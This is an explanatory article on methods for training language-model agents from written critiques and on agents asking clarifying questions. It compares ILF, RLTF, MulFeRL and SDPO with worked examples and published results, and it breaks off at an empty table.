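# Training AI agents to learn from natural-language feedback and to ask clarifying questions when uncertain

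## What language feedback and clarifying questions are

Language feedback is a comment in ordinary words on what was right, wrong or missing in an AI agent's work. A clarifying question is one the agent asks a person, before or during a task, to narrow down what the person wants. The agents discussed here are mostly language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with tools that let them open files, run code or send messages. Language models need special methods for both, partly because the usual way of training a model by trial and error takes in a single number per attempt and cannot use written comments.

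Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the old reports" in a folder that several colleagues share. The folder holds quarterly reports, drafts, and some signed contracts that somebody filed under "Reports 2021". The agent can guess what the user means and start deleting. If it guesses wrong, the user can correct it afterwards by saying "you deleted signed contracts; keep anything signed". Or the agent can first ask whether the contracts count as reports. The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the agent needs to satisfy the user. Here it leaves out the rule about keeping signed documents, which the user had in mind from the start.

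### Training on examples and training on scores

In training, a language model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible output for a given input. Given the request and the list of files, the policy might put 70% on deleting everything from before 2023, 20% on deleting only drafts and 10% on asking a clarifying question. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, so ten rollouts on the same folder can end differently. Training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine these probabilities.

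The simplest method is fine-tuning on examples. Somebody writes out a good attempt, in which the agent lists the files, leaves the contracts alone and deletes the rest, and training raises the probability of each token in it. Nguyen (2022) points out in a University of Maryland doctoral dissertation, *Enriching Communication Between Humans and AI Agents*, that this requires the teacher to know the agent's actions well enough to demonstrate them. An office worker who can say "keep anything signed" may not know which file commands would do that.

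Reinforcement learning drops the demonstration. The model makes its own attempts and a scorer gives each one a scalar reward, a single number such as 1 for a folder that ends up right and 0 for any other. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used version that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of G rollouts on the same task and compares them with each other. In the plain form that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's average:

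A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

If one rollout in four succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25, so the success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, and the update makes the successful rollout's tokens more probable and the failures' tokens less probable. The common formula, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, also divides by the group's standard deviation, rescaling the advantages without changing their signs. Because an advantage is only a comparison with the other attempts, practitioners often sample far more rollouts per task than older methods need, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

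Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log [p(i) / q(i)]

Here p and q are two probability distributions over the same options. If the student reaches a signed contract and gives 0.8 to "delete" and 0.2 to "keep", while the teacher gives 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.36 from student to teacher (with natural logarithms) and about 1.15 from teacher to student, so the direction matters. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Distillation provides a separate target at each token, which is much more detailed than one number per rollout, but it needs a teacher that is better than the student. Hübotter and colleagues note that such a teacher is often unavailable when the aim is to surpass existing models.

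### What a score leaves out

Four rollouts on the shared folder might score 0, 0, 0 and 1. The first deletes everything, the second handles forty files correctly and then deletes the contracts, the third deletes nothing, and the fourth gets it right. The three failures have the same advantage, although the second was one step from success, so the update makes its forty good decisions less likely along with the bad one. Unlike the score, the user's correction identifies which action was wrong and what property of the files made it wrong, and it gives a rule that will still apply next month in a different folder. Hübotter and colleagues give a similar example from programming, in which a failed test returns the type of error (a division by zero), the line where it happened and the input that caused it, while a pass/fail score would return only a 0.

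Suppose all four rollouts delete the contracts, which is likely enough because nothing in the request warns against it. Every score is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. The update then makes no rollout more or less likely, and learning stalls. The same happens when all four succeed. Dividing by the standard deviation does not help, because it is also zero, and the small constant that implementations add only prevents division by zero. A person who saw four zeros would conclude that the approach was wrong, but GRPO uses only the differences within the group. Written corrections to the four rollouts would still contain the rule about signatures.

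Numerical feedback has a large advantage over language feedback because its learning objective is obvious. Nguyen observes that an agent given a reward should maximize it, whereas nobody knows what single objective an agent should pursue when the feedback is a sentence. Language feedback can also be wrong, and a model that learns to obey every critique will obey the bad ones. But scores from people are less precise and consistent than scores from a test suite. When Nguyen simulated human ratings of machine translations, with a coarse scale, one rating per translation and noise from disagreement among raters, a then state-of-the-art reinforcement-learning algorithm did substantially worse than it did with ideal rewards.

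### Teaching in words

Experiments on learning from a teacher's replies predate today's language models. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) built ten kinds of supervision into question-answering dialogues, from a yes or no to hints, full corrections, and replies that the learner gets only by asking "Can you help me?". The learner was a small neural network that picked its answer from a list. One training method imitated only rewarded answers. Another, forward prediction, ignored rewards and trained the network to predict the teacher's next reply. The table gives test accuracy on questions about films when only 1% of the answers in the training dialogues were correct.

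| What the teacher provides | Imitating rewarded answers | Predicting the teacher's reply | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26% | 24% | 34% |
| A hint after a wrong answer | 28% | 42% | 32% |
| The right answer after a wrong one | 27% | 58% | 62% |
| The right answer, but never a reward | 21% | 58% | 50% |

More informative replies helped the method that used them and did almost nothing for the method that used only rewards. Forward prediction can work without any reward because predicting whether the teacher will reply "right" or "wrong" requires some information about the right answer. The result is more fragile than it appears in the table. On a second set of questions, about very short stories, imitating rewarded answers reached about 90% in each of the first three rows, so learning from the teacher's words was not always better. When Weston skewed the learner's wrong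 answers on the stories towards one answer, forward prediction with yes-or-no replies fell from 93% to 68%. The teacher was also a script with a handful of stock phrases. A follow-up, *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), added replies written by crowd workers and found that learning from text worked under certain conditions.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied unscripted feedback in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* by pairing 208 people in a game. One player, the learner, steered a robot that collected coloured shapes of unknown value. The other, the teacher, could see the values and sent chat messages after each round. They sorted the messages into evaluative feedback ("good job"), imperative feedback, which names what the learner should have done, and descriptive feedback, which states what the teacher likes or dislikes in general. Evaluative comments appeared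 in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptive feedback and move to evaluative feedback as the learner improved. In the folder example, "keep anything signed" is phrased as a command but works as descriptive feedback, because it attaches a value to a property and so applies to files that neither party has looked at yet.

Their software learners treated each message as evidence about the teacher's hidden preferences. A program extracted the message's sentiment ζ and the features f it referred to, and assumed that ζ is roughly f · w, where w holds the value the teacher puts on each feature. Each message then updated the estimate of w. The best version also assumed that people mention what matters, so it treated features a message left out as less important. With live human teachers, it averaged 42.8% of the highest possible score,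 compared with 44.3% for human learners, who could also see their score. A simpler version without that assumption averaged 34.7%. The gap suggests that much of the information in human feedback lies in what people choose to mention, though a game with three colours and three shapes is an easy test of this.

The same comment can also have very different effects depending on when the agent receives it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use feedback in words, divides the field by this timing. Language can define the task before the agent starts, as the request and the description of the folder do. It can also arrive while the agent works and redirect the current attempt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the lesson is lost the next time unless some memory stores it. Or language can enter training and change the weights,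 which affects every later task. These training methods range from using the full critique to reducing it to a preference between two answers. The survey acknowledges that several methods fit more than one category.

Changing the model's weights matters because the person who gave the feedback is usually not there the next time. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) notes that a program can keep receiving error messages after deployment, while most human feedback stops. The aim is then to internalise the feedback so that the first attempt improves without a critique. None of the thirteen subcategories in the survey by Tayal and colleagues is for questions an agent asks its user.

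### Three kinds of uncertainty

An agent about to delete files can be unsure in several ways, and asking the user helps with only some of them. It may be unsure what the request means, such as whether "old" means older than a year or replaced by a newer version, and whether contracts count. It may be unsure about the world, such as whether a backup exists or whether "Q3 final" is really the last version. It may also be unsure about its own ability, such as whether it can recognise a signature on a poor scan.

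Different kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. The agent can often settle a doubt about the world by looking, and a doubt about its ability by trying the step on a copy or handing it to someone else. But opening more files will not reveal whether the user cares about signatures, so the agent has to ask or infer the answer from what it knows about this user. These kinds of uncertainty overlap in practice. Whether a contract is still in force is a question of fact, for example, but the user decides whether it matters. An agent that measures only its overall confidence cannot tell which remedy to use.

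*Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) similarly separates three causes of mistakes: the learner fails to understand the question, fails to reason from facts it has, or lacks the facts. The first cause is narrower than doubt about what a request means, because the paper produced it with spelling mistakes. Each misspelled question still had one definite meaning, which a paraphrase could make clear. "Delete the old reports" is vague even though it is spelled correctly, and a paraphrase would be just as vague.

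### One exchange after the act, one before

A user might tell an agent to "keep anything signed" either as a correction or in answer to the agent's question. Both give the agent information about the task, which is the main reason for treating learning from feedback and asking questions together. A correction comes only after the agent has made a mistake, and some mistakes cannot be undone. Asking a question takes the user's time, even in the many cases where the agent's guess would have been fine. The agent also has to notice that something is missing before it can ask, whereas a user can correct something the agent would never have thought to ask about.

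Li and colleagues gave their learner a reward of 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus a penalty if it had asked a question. The learner asked less often as the penalty rose. They also found that a learner that always asked in training did worse than one that never asked if it could not ask in the test. On the misspelled questions, it scored 64%, compared with 75% for the learner that never asked and 89% for one that could ask in both training and testing.

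Nguyen's dissertation explicitly joins the two directions. It criticizes training that lets people communicate with agents only through rewards and action labels, and evaluation that counts only what an agent achieves alone, which favours agents that continue when they should consult somebody. Half of the dissertation covers teaching in words. If a robot asked to bring a mug returns with a spoon, the teacher describes what it did ("bring a spoon"), and the robot learns what that instruction means. An agent trained with this kind of feedback learned to turn instructions into regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, with 88% success, compared with 0% for a reinforcement-learning baseline.

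In the other half, agents could ask for information while navigating simulated buildings, and they completed up to seven times as many tasks as an agent on its own. They mostly asked where they were and where the goal was, which is closer to uncertainty about the world than about the request. Nguyen simulated the people in both halves, citing the cost and risk of experiments with real people. The teacher was a model trained to describe actions, and the navigation helper answered with lists of features instead of sentences.

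## Training on revised answers and on the critiques themselves

After a critique such as "you deleted signed contracts; keep anything signed", an agent can restore the folder and try again, and its second attempt will often be right. That second attempt also shows how the agent should have handled the original request. An early method for large language models trains on such examples directly. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call it Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), and it extends a report of their own from 2022. It has five steps:

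1. The model writes an answer y₀ to a request x.
2. A person writes a critique c of that answer.
3. A model reads x, y₀ and c and writes several revisions.
4. A scorer picks the revision y₁ that makes the best use of the critique.
5. Fine-tuning raises log π(y₁ | x), the log-probability of that revision given the request alone.

In the last step, the training example leaves out the first answer and the critique, so the model learns to apply the feedback the first time it sees a request.

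Scheurer and colleagues derive ILF from an ideal policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the answer's quality and β sets how strongly the policy favours better answers. Minimising the KL divergence from this ideal policy to the model amounts to fine-tuning on samples from the ideal policy. Nobody can draw those samples, so ILF uses revisions, which should come close because a person's critique shaped them. Strictly, each revision then needs an importance weight, the ratio of its probability under the ideal policy to its probability under the procedure that produced it. The second probability can't be computed here, so Scheurer and colleagues treat it as constant. They also take β to infinity, which leaves only the best revision.

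### What people's critiques added

The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators from Surge AI critiqued 5,000 summaries, and each critique had to address the most important shortcoming. The same annotators also wrote an ideal summary of each post and chose the better of two other summaries, so that critiques could be compared with demonstrations and preferences. The data and the human evaluations cost $40,000 in total. The models were versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, because smaller ones could hardly use feedback. On the simple task of removing particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest models produced exactly the right sentence 36% to 39% of the time, and the next largest did so 6% to 8% of the time.

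Human evaluators compared the revisions with the original summaries and checked whether each revision fixed the critique's main point.

| Revision | Preferred to the original | Fixes the main point |
|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With the critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Much of the improvement came from asking for a second try. The critique more clearly helped fix the specific fault, although half of the revisions still failed to fix it. To choose among five revisions, the researchers asked the model whether each one was an improvement that used the feedback, worded the question five ways, and averaged the answers. The chosen revision beat a random one in 56% of comparisons. The longest revision won 65%, so the evaluators may have been partly rewarding length.

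Scheurer and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions and had evaluators compare its summaries with the annotators' own. The evaluators preferred the model's summary 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% after fine-tuning on the human summaries, 27.3% after fine-tuning on the original, uncritiqued summaries, and 22.5% for the model that wrote those originals. Fine-tuning on the originals, which used no feedback, therefore produced about half of the gain over that model. The 2.4-point lead over fine-tuning on human summaries is also small, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The researchers explain this lead by saying that a model can imitate text from a similar model more easily than text from people, even when the people write better.

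Preferences contributed more than critiques did. A reward model trained on the annotators' choices between pairs picked the best of 64 summaries from the original model, and these beat the summaries from every fine-tuned model used without this selection. With the same selection, the ILF model matched the human summaries, with a win rate of 50.8%, though that figure comes from a separate evaluation.

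The 2022 report found a benefit from only 100 critiques, but the larger study did not reproduce it. The researchers wrote the 2022 critiques themselves and often described what the ideal summary should include. The crowd workers' critiques in the larger study were more varied. Scheurer and colleagues consider this a likely reason for the different results, and it was an early sign that results depend on how much of the answer a critique contains.

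*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied ILF to short Python programs. Unit tests, which run a program and check its output, replaced the judgement about which revision was best. The researchers used tasks that a model with 6.1 billion parameters had never solved. Annotators chose failed programs that looked easy to repair and wrote what was wrong with each and how to fix it. One program was supposed to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The annotator wrote that it added the three lowest numbers of any sign and needed to disregard negatives and zero.

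The small model repaired few programs at first. Within ten tries it fixed 13.8% when given the right critique and 4.0% when given an unrelated one, so the content of the critique mattered. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a separate copy of the model on repairs that the annotators had written, and kept only the new repairs that passed every test. The dataset had 195 critiques, each paired with a human repair. Each pair took 27 minutes and cost $23 on average.

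Fine-tuning on the model-written repairs raised first-try success by 10 percentage points (38% in relative terms), which implies a rise from about 26% to 36%. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own solutions gave a result 14 points lower than fine-tuning on the repairs, so it apparently made the model worse. These effects are large for so little data, but the test had only 100 tasks. Final success was far lower when a language model wrote the critiques than when humans did.

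### Why practice at revising does not fix the first answer

ILF collects critiques in batches and then fine-tunes. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* puts the critique inside reinforcement learning, so the model keeps receiving comments on its latest attempts. In Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback (RLTF), the model answers a request x with y₀ and earns a reward r₀. A feedback provider then writes a critique c. The model reads a new input x′, which contains the request, the first answer and the critique, and writes a revision y₁ that earns a reward r₁. At test time the model receives no critique, and only its first answer counts.

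The obvious approach, maximising r₀ + r₁ with GRPO, trains the model to revise because rewarding a good revision raises π(y₁ | x′), the probability of that text given the request and the critique. But the second reward never directly raises π(y₁ | x), and the user's next request arrives as x, without a critique. The agent gets better at responding to "keep anything signed" but may still delete contracts until someone says this. The objective would still make sense if the critique were replaced with meaningless filler.

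The experiments mostly show this pattern. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about five people who each always tell the truth or always lie. After two-turn GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 63.6% of the puzzles on its second attempt and 35.2% on its first. Ordinary GRPO, which never used a critique, reached 37.3% on the first attempt. On Shortest Path, which asks for a route through a grid with obstacles, two-turn GRPO reached 83.6% on the second attempt and 38.4% on the first, and the first-attempt score was almost the same as ordinary GRPO's.

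Binary Matrix, a puzzle in which the model must find the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, is a large exception. Two-turn GRPO raised first-attempt accuracy to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for ordinary GRPO. The untrained model solved only 0.1% of these puzzles, so the extra attempts may have produced the rare successes it needed to start learning. Training a model to revise can therefore improve its first answers, though the objective doesn't guarantee this.

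### RLTF-SD: crediting a revision to the first attempt

RLTF-SD (the SD stands for self-distillation) does what ILF does in its last step, but with an advantage attached. For N attempts at the same request, it adds this update to the ordinary two-turn one:

(1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(y₁,ᵢ | x), with Aᵢ = r₁,ᵢ − b₀

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. The baseline b₀ is the mean reward of the first answers. GRPO would normally subtract the mean reward of the revisions instead, since those are the texts the update scores.

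That choice would waste most of the best feedback, the critiques whose revisions almost always succeed. If each of N revisions succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all succeed or all fail is pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. With 8 revisions and a 95% success rate, this is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, plus a negligible chance that all fail. Every advantage would be zero in about two-thirds of these groups, so the model would learn nothing from them.

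Using the first-turn mean as the baseline compares revisions with unaided attempts. If 2 of 8 first answers are right, b₀ is 0.25. Eight correct revisions then have an advantage of 0.75 each, whereas the second-turn mean would give them 0. As the first answers improve, b₀ rises and this advantage shrinks, reaching zero once the model always answers correctly without the critique. If every first answer and every revision is wrong, the advantages are also zero, so the critique provides no training signal under this method.

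Another possible baseline is each attempt's own first reward, which makes the advantage r₁ − r₀. This measures improvement directly, but one attempt's reward varies more than the average of eight. It also gives a correct revision zero advantage when the first answer was correct too, even if the second solution is cleaner.

#### Dropping the importance weights

RLTF-SD uses revisions the model wrote after reading a critique to update how it answers without one. The exact correction for this mismatch multiplies each term by the importance weight π(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x′). If a revision is half as likely without the critique as with it, the update gives it a weight of one half. On average, the weighted update equals the true gradient of first-attempt success.

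The weight for a whole answer is the product of the weights for its tokens, so small differences compound. On problems from AIME24, a 2024 mathematics competition for school students, the logarithms of the two probabilities differed by an average of 0.129 per token, or about 14%. Over a whole answer, the average difference was 142, a factor of roughly 10⁶². With ratios that large, a few answers would dominate every update and most would have almost no effect.

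In the experiments, training remained unstable even with clipping, a common remedy that limits the importance weights to a narrow range. RLTF-SD therefore drops the weights and counts every revision in proportion to its advantage alone. As a result, the update no longer follows the exact gradient. It makes the model's first attempts more like successful revisions, including ones that it would hardly ever have written unaided. The proof that the first-turn mean introduces no bias assumes the importance weights, so it does not cover the final algorithm, and the evidence for that version is experimental.

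#### Rejection sampling as a special case

Setting Aᵢ = r₁,ᵢ, with no baseline and no importance weights, turns the method into rejection sampling. The model learns to imitate only the revisions that succeed, which is how Chen and colleagues selected repaired programs, and a successful revision counts the same on every task. Under RLTF-SD, a successful revision has an advantage of 0.9 on a task where one first attempt in ten succeeds and 0.1 where nine in ten do, so training concentrates on tasks where first attempts usually fail. A failed revision has a negative advantage, −b₀, and becomes less likely.

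When no first attempt succeeds, b₀ is 0 and the two methods make the same update, so the baseline matters only after the model has begun to succeed. In tests on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, rejection sampling still did worse than both RLTF-SD and a variant that used the second-turn mean.

### RLTF-FM: learning to predict the critique

RLTF-FM (feedback modelling) uses the critique itself as training text. Alongside two-turn reinforcement learning, the model reads a request and its own answer and learns to predict what the critic wrote. The extra loss is:

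L = −log π(c | x, y₀)

The input includes an instruction to write a critique, so the model does not criticise when it should answer. The experiments weighted this loss at 0.2. The idea goes back to Weston's forward prediction.

Learning to predict critiques can improve a model's answers because both tasks use the same weights. To predict that a critic will object to a blocked move in a grid, a model needs an internal representation of which cells are open, and it can use the same representation to find a route. A critique also provides a training target at every token, even when all attempts fail. With rewards, if a fraction ε of attempts succeeds, estimating even one component of the gradient takes on the order of 1/ε attempts, which is about a thousand attempts for the untrained model on Binary Matrix. The paper's theory shows, under simplified conditions, that predicting critiques changes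 parts of the representation that rare rewards hardly affect, but it does not prove that rewards then improve.

A model trained this way can also criticise itself at test time. It writes an answer, predicts a critique, revises, and repeats. Up to five such rounds improved the answers on Knights and Knaves and a set of 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), with most of the benefit in the first few. On the mathematics problems, GRPO with an extra reward for self-critiques that led to good revisions improved about as much over the rounds as GRPO without it. Adding the prediction loss made a clear difference.

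### Large gains on puzzles, small ones on competition mathematics

The learner in all these experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The table shows results for first attempts, made without a critique. For the two mathematics tests, the learner trained on a separate set of 17,000 competition problems. LitBench measures story writing, and a language model scores the stories.

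| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Two-turn GRPO | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME24 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench (1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

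On two of the puzzle tasks, both methods had more than twice the success rate of either form of GRPO. With 200 test puzzles per task, these differences are far too large to be chance. The paper also compared both methods with Feedback Descent, which rewrites the prompt without changing the weights. On the puzzles, Feedback Descent scored close to the untrained model.

The mathematics results are much weaker. AIME24 has 30 problems, so a rise from 5.8% to 8.8% means about one more problem solved on average. After training on a different and harder set of problems, both methods reached 5.8%, compared with 4.2% for GRPO and 5.0% for two-turn GRPO. The paper attributes the difference between domains to the fact that the same program generates the training and test puzzles, while the competition problems vary more. The results suggest that the methods help a lot when practising one kind of task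 but improve general mathematical ability only modestly.

To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each one with a single sentence saying whether the previous answer was correct. RLTF-SD did clearly worse with this feedback on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. For two-turn GRPO on Knights and Knaves, the replacement made almost no difference to the first answer, which fits the explanation that this kind of training barely uses the critique to improve the first answer.

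People could not easily provide feedback on this scale. Each update used 32 tasks with 8 attempts each, and a Shortest Path run lasted about 616 updates, for a total of nearly 158,000 first attempts. Chen and colleagues paid $23 for a critique and a repaired program together, and at that price critiquing every first attempt would cost about $3.6 million. The total would be lower in practice because a correct first answer ends the exchange early, but the experiments are still evidence about a highly capable critic that can give feedback at this scale.

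### Critiques that give the answer away

That critic was about thirty times the size of the learner. Its prompt contained the problem and the learner's solution, but no reference answer. The critic was asked to analyze the solution and then give concrete hints in under 200 words, ending with a verdict. But a model of that size can solve many of these problems itself, and the prompt did not include an instruction to withhold its own solution.

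The paper prints three of its critiques, and two contain the answer. In one, the learner had declared a grid impassable, and the critique listed every cell on a valid route to the destination. In the other, the learner had added 54,872 and 1,969 incorrectly, and the critique gave the correct sum, which was also the final answer. The third, on a Knights and Knaves solution, was closer to teaching because it pointed out a circular argument and suggested testing assumptions for contradictions, without saying who was lying.

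Even there, the revision is a doubtful example to learn from. It reaches the right answer, but its fourteen steps name methods such as a truth table without carrying any out. The reward depends only on the final answer, so RLTF-SD would count this as a success and train the model to imitate it on the first attempt.

Leaked answers alone cannot explain the gains on the puzzles. The test puzzles were new and came without critiques, so the learner must have acquired some general skill. But if the critiques contained solutions, that skill likely came in part from the larger model. The revisions would then be partly the larger model's work in the learner's words, and RLTF-SD would be close to distillation from a stronger teacher. Its advantage would shrink where no stronger model exists. RLTF-FM is more exposed to this problem because it trains the learner to reproduce the critic's text, including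 any solution in it.

The test with "correct" and "incorrect" removes both the diagnosis and the leaked answer, so it can't separate these explanations. A direct test would delete only the answers from the critiques, or train the same learner on the critic's own solutions for comparison. The paper reports neither, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from leaked solutions.

Before any training, a second attempt with a critique raised the learner's success on Knights and Knaves from 5.8% to 11.9% but made no difference on Shortest Path or Binary Matrix. Either the critic rarely gave complete solutions to these puzzles, or the learner could not yet use them. On MATH500, where a final number is easy to copy, a critique raised the untrained learner's success from 37.6% to 58.3%. But the lasting benefit over GRPO was small there, which suggests that the learner learns little from copying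 final numbers.

This problem mostly concerns tasks with a fixed answer. A critic that reveals the route through one grid teaches the agent nothing it can use in the next. But when the agent is missing a rule, such as "keep anything signed", the critique is meant to state it.

### MulFeRL: asking for a critique only when every attempt fails

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques more sparingly and also provides an outside test of RLTF-FM. Its method samples eight attempts at each problem. If some succeed and others fail, the model learns from the contrast through ordinary GRPO, without a critique. If all eight succeed, the method skips the problem. If all eight fail, a critic reads the attempts and writes one joint critique, and the model tries eight more times. If those fail too, the model can receive a second critique.

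If the new attempts have mixed results, GRPO compares them with each other. If they all succeed, GRPO again has no difference in results to learn from, so a second loss pairs each success with an earlier failure and trains the model to favour the success. As the formulas are written, the successful answers keep the critique in their context, whereas RLTF-SD removes it. Any benefit for the first attempt must therefore carry over through the shared weights. MulFeRL may make this easier by placing the critique in a fixed slot inside the model's reasoning that stays empty when there is no feedback. Replacing the slot with an ordinary prompt lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME24 score from 24.0% to 20.7%.

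The first learner averaged 46.3% over eight mathematics and science tests when trained using MulFeRL with GPT-4o as the critic, compared with 39.6% using GRPO. The same team also ran RLTF-FM with critiques from GPT-4o, and it scored 39.1%. A second learner, Qwen3-4B, averaged 61.2% with GRPO, and the team trained it with four different critics.

| Critic | RLTF-FM | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.4% | 61.3% |
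| A frozen copy of the learner | 59.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.4% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 68.4% |

RLTF-FM beat GRPO only with the two GPT-4o critics, and by less than two points. This fits the concern that predicting critiques partly means imitating the critic, which helps little when the critic is no better than the learner. The comparison is limited because Li and colleagues may not have tuned RLTF-FM, a competitor's method, as carefully as their own, and they did not test it on the puzzles where it had done best.

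The MulFeRL result with a frozen copy of the learner as the critic is the best evidence here that critiques can help even when they don't come from a stronger model. The copy had no more mathematical knowledge than the learner started with, yet MulFeRL still beat GRPO by more than four points. Some of that gain may come from extra practice, however. MulFeRL makes up to 24 attempts at a problem that GRPO would drop after 8, and the main experiments don't include a GRPO baseline with the same number of attempts.

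## Training a model to match itself after it has seen the feedback

Training on a revised answer teaches the model to copy the new text without marking which part of the old answer was wrong. In the shared folder example, a rewritten attempt mixes the one correction that matters, keeping the contracts, with hundreds of tokens that didn't need to change. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in January 2026, keeps the original attempt and uses the feedback to work out how each of its tokens should change. The same model serves as the student, which receives only the request, and the self-teacher, which also receives the feedback.

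### Scoring the same answer twice

SDPO repeats four steps:

1. The student samples a group of answers to a request x.
2. A feedback provider returns feedback f on each answer y.
3. The self-teacher reads the request and the feedback, and computes how probable each token of the same answer y now is.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities at every position towards the self-teacher's.

The third step scores an existing answer, which takes much less time than writing a new one, so SDPO is only slightly slower than GRPO. If another attempt in the same group produced a correct answer, the self-teacher's input can also include it.

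The loss adds up the mismatch over all positions t in the answer:

L(θ) = Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ stopgrad[π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t)] )

Here θ is the model's weights and y_<t is the tokens before position t. The stopgrad operator treats the self-teacher's probabilities as constants. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback.

Minimising this loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a separate advantage for every possible next token ŷ:

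A_t(ŷ) = log [ π_θ(ŷ | x, f, y_<t) / π_θ(ŷ | x, y_<t) ]

Suppose the agent has reached a signed contract. The student gives "delete" a probability of 0.8 and "keep" 0.2. With "keep anything signed" in the input, the self-teacher gives "delete" 0.2 and "keep" 0.8. The advantage of "delete" is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, and the advantage of "keep" is about +1.39. On the files that the agent handled correctly, the comment should barely change the probabilities, so the advantages are close to zero.

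Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote one, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The self-teacher's probabilities differed from the student's at only a few tokens, mainly where the code sets the end of the range. In practice, SDPO computes an advantage for each of the 100 most likely tokens at each position and one for all the other tokens combined. A 500-token answer therefore has 50,500 advantages, compared with one in GRPO.

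SDPO computes its advantages from the model's own reading of the feedback, whereas GRPO computes them from actual rewards. If the feedback is misleading or the model misreads it, SDPO's update pushes the model in the wrong direction, and the loss contains no reward that would correct the error.

### Results on programming and science

The main test used 131 contest programming problems from the LiveCodeBench v6 benchmark. A program provided the feedback, which consisted of error messages and failed tests. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

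Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, point out that the same 131 problems were used for both training and evaluation. Training used half of the tests for each problem, and evaluation used all of them. GRPO had the same exposure, so the comparison between the two methods is fair, but the figures measure how well the model learned these problems and are weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.5% without this training, so its score is not directly comparable.

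Hübotter and colleagues also fine-tuned the student on successful answers that the self-teacher wrote, a method close to ILF. That version reached 42.7%, well below SDPO, and its scores on tests of other abilities fell slightly more than SDPO's. They also tried averaging SDPO's advantages over each answer into a single number, as in GRPO. This beat GRPO but fell short of the full method, so the feedback and the token-by-token advantages each contributed.

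When the environment returns only a score, SDPO can still run by using a successful attempt as feedback on failed attempts at the same question. In tests of two models on four fields of science and one tool-use task, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO was ahead in seven of the ten combinations of model and task. The largest gap was in chemistry, where Olmo3-7B reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. GRPO scored higher in biology with both models. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues took as a sign of more efficient reasoning.

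The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on one very hard programming problem at a time to study the case in which every attempt fails and GRPO stalls. On these nine problems, 64 attempts by the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of including a success. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for a long conversation that accumulated the feedback. The set included only problems that at least one of these methods solved, so the percentages overstate success on hard problems in general.

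At first, even the self-teacher could not solve most of the hard problems. One round of feedback improved only individual steps, but these improvements accumulated in the weights.

### What the self-teacher needs

Written feedback was only one source of the gains. Hübotter and colleagues varied the self-teacher's input and measured accuracy on the programming problems for the self-teacher before training and the student after 60 updates.

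| Added to the self-teacher's input | Self-teacher, before training | Student, after training |
|---|---|---|
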